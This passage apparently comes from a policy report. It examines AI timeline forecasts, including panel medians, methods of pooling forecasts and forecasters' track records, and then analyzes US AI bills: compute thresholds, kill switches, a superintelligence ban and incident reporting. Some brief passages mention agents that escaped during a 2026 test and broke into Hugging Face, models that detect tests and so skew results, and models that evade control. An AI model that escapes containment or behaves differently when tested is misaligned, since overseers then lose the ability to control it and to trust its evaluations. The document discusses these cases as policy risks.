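(1/99 × 1/9 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.104

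Odds of 0.104 correspond to a probability of 0.104 / 1.104, or about 9%.

The methods also differ in how much their results change when one person gives a more extreme forecast. The last column shows the results if the most doubtful person says 0.1% instead of 1%.

| Method | Pooled forecast | If the lowest forecast falls to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.3% | 20.0% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.4% | 4.6% |

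A panelist who says 50% raises the panel's mean forecast, and a very confident doubter can halve the geometric mean. The median does not depend on how extreme either forecast is. When some panelists put a danger at one in ten and others at one in a million, the choice of method can determine whether the pooled number looks alarming.

LEAP mostly reports medians, while AI Impacts averages whole probability curves, so some of the difference between their dates may come from how they combine forecasts. LEAP does use averages when the answers must add up to 100%, as with the 23% for rapid progress by 2030. The median answer to that question was 20%.

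### The June 2026 update

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about AGI in April and May 2026 and published the answers in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The report defines AGI as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional by 2025 standards on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system can cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it does.

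The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance before 2100 at 80%. On the assumption that it happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. It's easy to drop the assumption and say that experts give AGI even odds by 2050, but the chance is lower than that:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

By the same method, the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they treat the medians of separate questions as one person's answers. A footnote in the update describes AGI differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher standard of performance than the 90th percentile but doesn't require it in every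 occupation, so anyone who quotes 2050 should include the full definition.

The panel's estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 rose in the update. Despite its title, the update has no earlier AGI date to compare with the new one. Panelists rated the impact on a scale from the forecaster Nate Silver, on which a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, is a 7, a technology of the century, such as electricity, is an 8, and a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

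The panel has become more impressed with AI, and the superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts. But the institute considers the question too subjective to settle, so it will never score these forecasts for accuracy.

The closest earlier forecast is from 2022, when a group of superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. The 2026 superforecasters' answers imply a little over a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The two forecasts used different definitions and judges, and some of the forecasters were different, so the doubling is only a rough indication of how much opinion has shifted.

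### The record since 2022

The 2022 forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a four-month tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes its four stages of deliberation. The organizers wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether short-term accuracy correlated with particular views about human extinction.

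By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned tests of AI. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
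|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of about 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% gets about 0.84, where lower is better. Someone who knew nothing about AI and guessed 50% would have scored 0.25.

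The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. One reason may be that the experts expected more technological change of every kind, which would have helped them on the AI questions but hurt them on those about hydrogen and carbon capture. For 2024, the experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were further off.

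Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

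Later forecasts about AI have also tended to be too low. For example, a model beat LEAP's forecast for a hard programming test soon after the survey closed. That miss is smaller than it sounds because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out. The model had solved five, and the experts had expected about two.

Forecasts of METR's time horizons became outdated even faster. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the longest tasks a model could complete with 80% reliability took a person an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes.

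Experts didn't expect AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly had a 50% horizon of about one work week. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon, and the same ratio would give Astra an 80% horizon of a little over seven hours. This estimate is rough, especially since METR had changed its tasks, but it suggests that AI is already close to the milestone experts expected in 2030.

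### Should forecasters now aim higher?

If forecasters have been too low for four years, an obvious remedy is to raise their current forecasts. For tests of what AI can do over the next year or two, the record supports this, or at least starting from the trend and going below it only with a reason. The spring 2026 panel had seen the Olympiad result and the earlier misses, and AI still nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast within weeks.

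Raising every forecast is harder to justify. The same improvement in language models lifted all four results that surprised forecasters from 2022 to 2025, so those surprises may amount to little more than one large error. Even if forecasts were perfectly calibrated, half of all outcomes would land above the median forecast. The panelists have also already raised some of their numbers, so a reader who raises them further may count the same evidence twice.

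The panel's misses also mostly concern tests that a computer can mark, whereas AGI as LEAP defines it has to be affordable and beat strong professionals at every kind of desk job. The panel may be too cautious about AGI as well, but its record on such tests is weak evidence either way. A reader who distrusts the panel could double its odds, though nobody has shown that two is the right factor. Doubling would turn 20% by 2039 into 33%, and 40% by 2050 into 57%. The probability would then reach 50% in the mid-2040s instead of the late 2050s.

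### Why a good two years says little about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters weren't noticeably more or less worried than the others.

Waiting a little longer won't help much in judging which forecast is better. Suppose one person puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, and both think the danger is spread evenly over the remaining 74 years. The first gives humanity a 99.7% chance of surviving the next two years, and the second gives it 99.997%. Surviving those two years would favor the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.003. Even someone who puts the chance of extinction within a single decade at 10%, close to Evan Hubinger's estimate, would give humanity a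 98% chance of surviving the next two years.

Skill at short-term forecasts may not carry over to long-term ones, such as forecasts for 2050. A person can predict AI test scores for 2028 well by extending the current trend, without knowing when that trend will change or whether anyone will be able to control the systems it leads to.

LEAP has still asked about catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly by 2030. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The figure for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%. A senator who sees a 30% chance of such rapid progress would get a 3% risk of rapid progress followed by an AI catastrophe. The 10% is the considered opinion of people who know the subject, but no track record supports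 it.

Researchers have looked for ways to score forecasts before their outcomes are known. One method, reciprocal scoring, gives people points for predicting what other forecasters will say. This can reward careful work, but if the whole panel shares a mistake, the method also rewards people for sharing it.

### Company leaders and the meaning of AGI

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compared LEAP's first results with forecasts by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The two sets of forecasts differ widely, but they were often about different things.

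Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that AGI might come in five to ten years, possibly at the lower end. By October 2026, he expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. His co-founder Shane Legg forecasts "Minimal AGI," his term for AI that can do the kinds of thinking a typical person can. In November, Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported that he provisionally put the chance of it arriving by then at 65%.

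| Forecaster | What AI has to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | Match a typical person's thinking | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Be better than almost everyone at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Show the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| LEAP's median expert, spring 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation, at a limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

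Legg and LEAP's experts could both be right, because an AI might think as well as a typical person in 2027 and still be worse at tax law than a very good tax lawyer in 2040. LEAP's date also requires AI to have mastered every non-physical occupation, so a single exception is enough to delay it. Suppose there are 200 such occupations, and by some year AI has a 99% chance of having mastered each one. If those chances were independent, the chance that it had mastered all 200 would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. In reality they wouldn't be independent, so the true figure would be higher.

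Definitions also affect LEAP's scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-winning novels and outdoes every freelance programmer, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world. Someone who expects superhuman office work and clumsy robots would hesitate to choose it. The "slow" scenario already includes robots that load a dishwasher in some homes, which *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* treats as a contested forecast. So a legislator can't tell from the panel's 23% for rapid progress how many experts expect rapid progress in software alone.

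Hassabis and the LEAP panel disagree about how fast AI will improve, and different definitions can't explain the whole gap between their dates. Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, which almost no professional at the 90th percentile could do. His standard is in that respect harder than LEAP's, yet his date is about twenty years earlier.

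Both sides have made poor forecasts. Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with models falling short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees in November 2026. One LEAP expert called Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months "a fantastic dud." Company leaders have done better on mathematics. Panelists who expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem often cited Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving one. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed such statements. An AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis within two years of his statement, though the model was another company's.

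Forecasts about jobs are easier to compare because they don't depend on a definition of AGI. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, well below the 6.8% that the recent trend implied. Official job figures will settle both forecasts by the end of 2030.

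## What AI bills assume about future capability

Congress will have to decide what to do about AI long before job figures for 2030 are available. Few AI bills contain an explicit forecast, but every bill must specify when its duties apply, and legislators can't choose that condition without some idea of what dangerous AI will look like. For example, a rule covering models that cost at least $100 million to train works only as long as dangerous models cost that much.

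### Which proposals are the same

Some of the names in press reports refer to overlapping proposals. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925 on LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page) is part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Roll Call (2026) described in June. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan lead both.

The Senate "AI safety bill" that Gold reported on September 10 is the one KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026) credited to Klobuchar. It came out of her talks with Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on a bill.

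The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is separate and a year older. The Lieu–Moran "kill switch" bill and the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026, are also separate. (Sanders's proposed halt to data center construction is another bill.) In total, there are five legislative proposals, one of which has no text, and President Trump's executive order of June 2.

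### Triggers that count computing power

Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* applies to AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the same threshold but also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud services. If a dollar bought 10¹⁸ operations (an invented round number), $100 million would buy 10²⁶, the threshold in the other two bills.

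All three bills assume that dangerous models need a lot of computing power. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed on December 4, 2026. The faster algorithms improve, the more capable a model can be while staying below the threshold. At a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, a developer in September 2027 would need only about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model that was at the threshold when Hawley introduced his bill in September 2025, and the bill wouldn't apply to the new model.

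Officials could correct this more easily under some bills than others. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the secretary of energy may propose a new definition, but Congress must approve it by enacting a resolution, which is about as hard as passing a new law. The FRONTIER Act requires a Commerce Department official to review its thresholds at least every two years and to take better algorithms into account. But the official may only raise the thresholds, and better algorithms are a reason to lower them. Raising them makes sense if chips get cheaper and algorithms stop improving, because ordinary models would then start to exceed them. Lieu and Moran would have the secretary of homeland security update their definitions every year, in either direction, and consider what the models can do. This is the most adaptable of the three arrangements, but a secretary who opposed regulation could use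 it to exempt nearly everyone.

Two of the bills also have revenue tests, which assume that a company will sell powerful AI before it builds dangerous AI. The kill switch bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer is "large" if over three years it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The thresholds for "very large" are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A startup that spent $5 billion on a model and sold nothing would be exempt from the kill switch bill. It would not be large under the FRONTIER Act either, though it would still have to report serious incidents if its model passed the computing threshold.

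### What the companies would have to do

A bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test advanced models, partly in secret and with experts who attack them as a skilled criminal would. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Anyone who released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. But the bill requires only participation, so a company could release a model that had done badly on the tests.

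The department would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules, such as licensing. It would also prepare options, including nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which limits the burden if progress is slow.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on private inspectors. Large developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay an outside auditor to check each year whether they follow it. Very large developers would also hire a federally licensed organization to judge at least every six months whether the plan is good enough. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon,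 a crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes this approach because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law, so inspectors can change their methods as models change. But that flexibility also makes the law vague, because inspectors would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody has reliable probabilities for either.

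Lieu and Moran's bill would require companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a proportionate response, from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. A company could appeal, but asking the secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order. Ignoring the order could cost up to $20 million a day. Over a year that would be $7.3 billion, or about 16% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is $1 million a day for each violation, so a single violation lasting a year would cost less than 1% of that revenue.

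### A ban that depends on its definition

The Sanders–Casar bill is the only one that would outlaw a level of capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

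Matching people across a broad range of tasks is closer to most definitions of AGI than to superintelligence, and the summary doesn't specify which people or how many tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If he was right, the ban could have covered a product already on sale. The sponsors' press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, sets a higher standard, referring to systems that "surpass human intelligence."

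The test for disempowering humanity is hard to apply because evaluators can measure how well a model hacks or deceives, but they can't safely find out whether it could overthrow a government. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of superintelligence is also hard to test. It requires human-level performance in most domains, long periods of autonomous work, and a potential to modify itself in ways that could escape control. But they use the term only to tell officials what to study, so a vague definition does little harm. Sanders and Casar attach penalties to theirs, including up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, so developers need to know which systems the definition covers.

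The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, described the agency as a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department would monitor models throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The pause has no fixed end date in the sponsors' summary, so a dispute over the department's budget or leadership could prolong it.

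### Reasonable care and voluntary review

The Senate negotiators considered a "duty of care," which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the government might also get the power to block some releases. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products.

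A duty to take reasonable care can adapt to more capable models without a new law, because conduct that is reasonable with a weak model may be reckless with a strong one. But Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable." If Congress left that to the courts, companies might not know what the duty required until after someone had sued.

Under Trump's June order, companies may voluntarily give the government early access to new models for evaluation, and Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* mentions a 30-day review period. Dean Ball called the order a mistake because he thought it was a step toward licensing and objected to the administration classifying the details. Dave Kasten, another policy commentator, considered 30 days a reasonable compromise but worried about models that companies use internally before release. He pointed out that Anthropic had been using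 Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it.

Relying on voluntary review carries little risk if AI progress is slow, but if progress is fast, it works only while every important company cooperates. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory audits and government-set standards, because voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow.

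### The proposals under slow and fast progress

| Measure | Trigger | If progress is slow | If progress is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban and pause | Human-level ability across many tasks, or the ability to disempower humanity | The pause delays useful models | Could prevent a disaster if rivals also stop |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing | More than 10²⁶ operations | Modest cost, ending after seven years | Gives early warning but misses efficient models |
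| Lieu–Moran kill switch | $100 million in computing and $500 million in revenue | Companies maintain a switch they seldom use | Can stop a company's own servers but not stolen copies |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for bigger companies | Companies pay for audits that find little | Allows emergency orders but misses efficient models |
| Senate duty of care | Catastrophic risks, with no agreed text | Duties stay light if risks do | Duties grow with the risks, but courts may be slow |
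| June executive order | A company's consent | Very low cost | Fails if an important company refuses |
| Existing law only | Whatever older laws happen to cover | No new cost | Officials have to improvise |

### Measures that work at either speed

Incident reporting is useful even if AI never improves again, since the agents that broke out in 2026 already exist. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report after it has good reason to believe a serious incident has happened, while the kill switch bill gives it 15 days. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing in July. If it had then reported at the deadline, officials would have heard roughly 17 days after the activity began with the FRONTIER Act in force, or after about four weeks with the kill switch bill.

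The kill switch bill might not have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in at all, because the break-in started in a test and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing." A regulator could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, but a company could argue that it was still under way. The FRONTIER Act lists loss of control as a reportable incident without that exception, though it doesn't define "loss of control."

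Testing is also useful whether AI progress is fast or slow, because it helps officials find out which is happening. Congress can relax the rules if scores level off, and it has evidence for stricter ones if they jump. One objection is that some models can detect tests, so a reassuring result may be wrong. Another is that a government office holding the weights of every leading model would be an attractive target for spies.

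Both problems require expert staff. The Great American AI Act draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, or about 30 cents per American. That is a small price for people who can tell whether a company is describing its own model truthfully, and a legislator who thinks rapid progress is unlikely could still reasonably support it.

A shutdown switch can be worthwhile even without rapid AI progress. In a statement from Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that customers will trust developers who can stop their agents. The switch would be less effective against a model whose weights someone had stolen or published, because the developer doesn't control those copies.

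### Rules that arrive too late

Even a well-designed rule can take effect after the models it was meant for are obsolete. METR's range for the doubling time since 2023 implies that time horizons would grow about five- to tenfold in the 360 days before Hawley and Blumenthal's plan was due. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write rules for licensing inspectors, and it gives very large developers up to a year after the first license is issued to hire an inspector. The inspectors' assessments might start 18 months after the law passed. By then, time horizons would be about 23 times as long if they doubled every four months and six times as long if they doubled every seven.

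Emergency powers are one way to address the delay. Under the kill switch bill, officials can order a shutdown only after an incident. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use when a catastrophe is impending. That protects better against fast progress, but only if the secretary is willing to use the power.

A late federal rule does more harm if state laws have been overridden. The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, enough time for nine doublings at the four-month rate. Obernolte's office says a uniform national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules. That would save companies money however fast AI progresses. But if progress is fast, states couldn't strengthen their rules while Congress was catching up. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires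 Critical Changes* objects to the override and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Anton Leicht, whom Transformer cites, argues instead that waiting for a better bill delays building the federal expertise that any bill would need.

### Measures that depend on one forecast

If progress is slow, a permanent ban on superintelligence would burden no one as long as it was narrow and had a clear test, because there would be nothing to ban. Under the Sanders–Casar definition, however, developers would have to stay well below an uncertain threshold, and the pause would apply whether or not superintelligence was near. A permanent ban also assumes that nobody will find a way to make such systems safe, or that Congress will repeal the ban if someone does.

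Rivals who keep developing AI during a pause are a problem mainly if progress is fast. Suppose a foreign competitor is six months behind and the United States pauses for two years. If the competitor continues at the same speed, it will be 18 months ahead when the pause ends. It might go more slowly without American chips or models to learn from, and the bill would make export controls and international agreements part of US policy. But nothing in the sponsors' summary makes the American ban depend on an agreement. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sanders's office, quotes Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in support of slowing down, but both made their support conditional on other countries doing the same.

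Leaving AI to existing law assumes the opposite, that new dangers will arrive slowly enough for older laws to handle them. Trump said in September that the government already had adequate tools. The events of June 12 partly support him. A Commerce Department export control directive led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline, which shows that officials can act forcefully without a new AI law. Lieu draws the opposite lesson, because the government had to use a trade rule that was not designed for AI emergencies, had no defined risk thresholds, and offered no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The directive also worked on a company that officials could reach and that complied. It would have done little about a model whose weights were already public.
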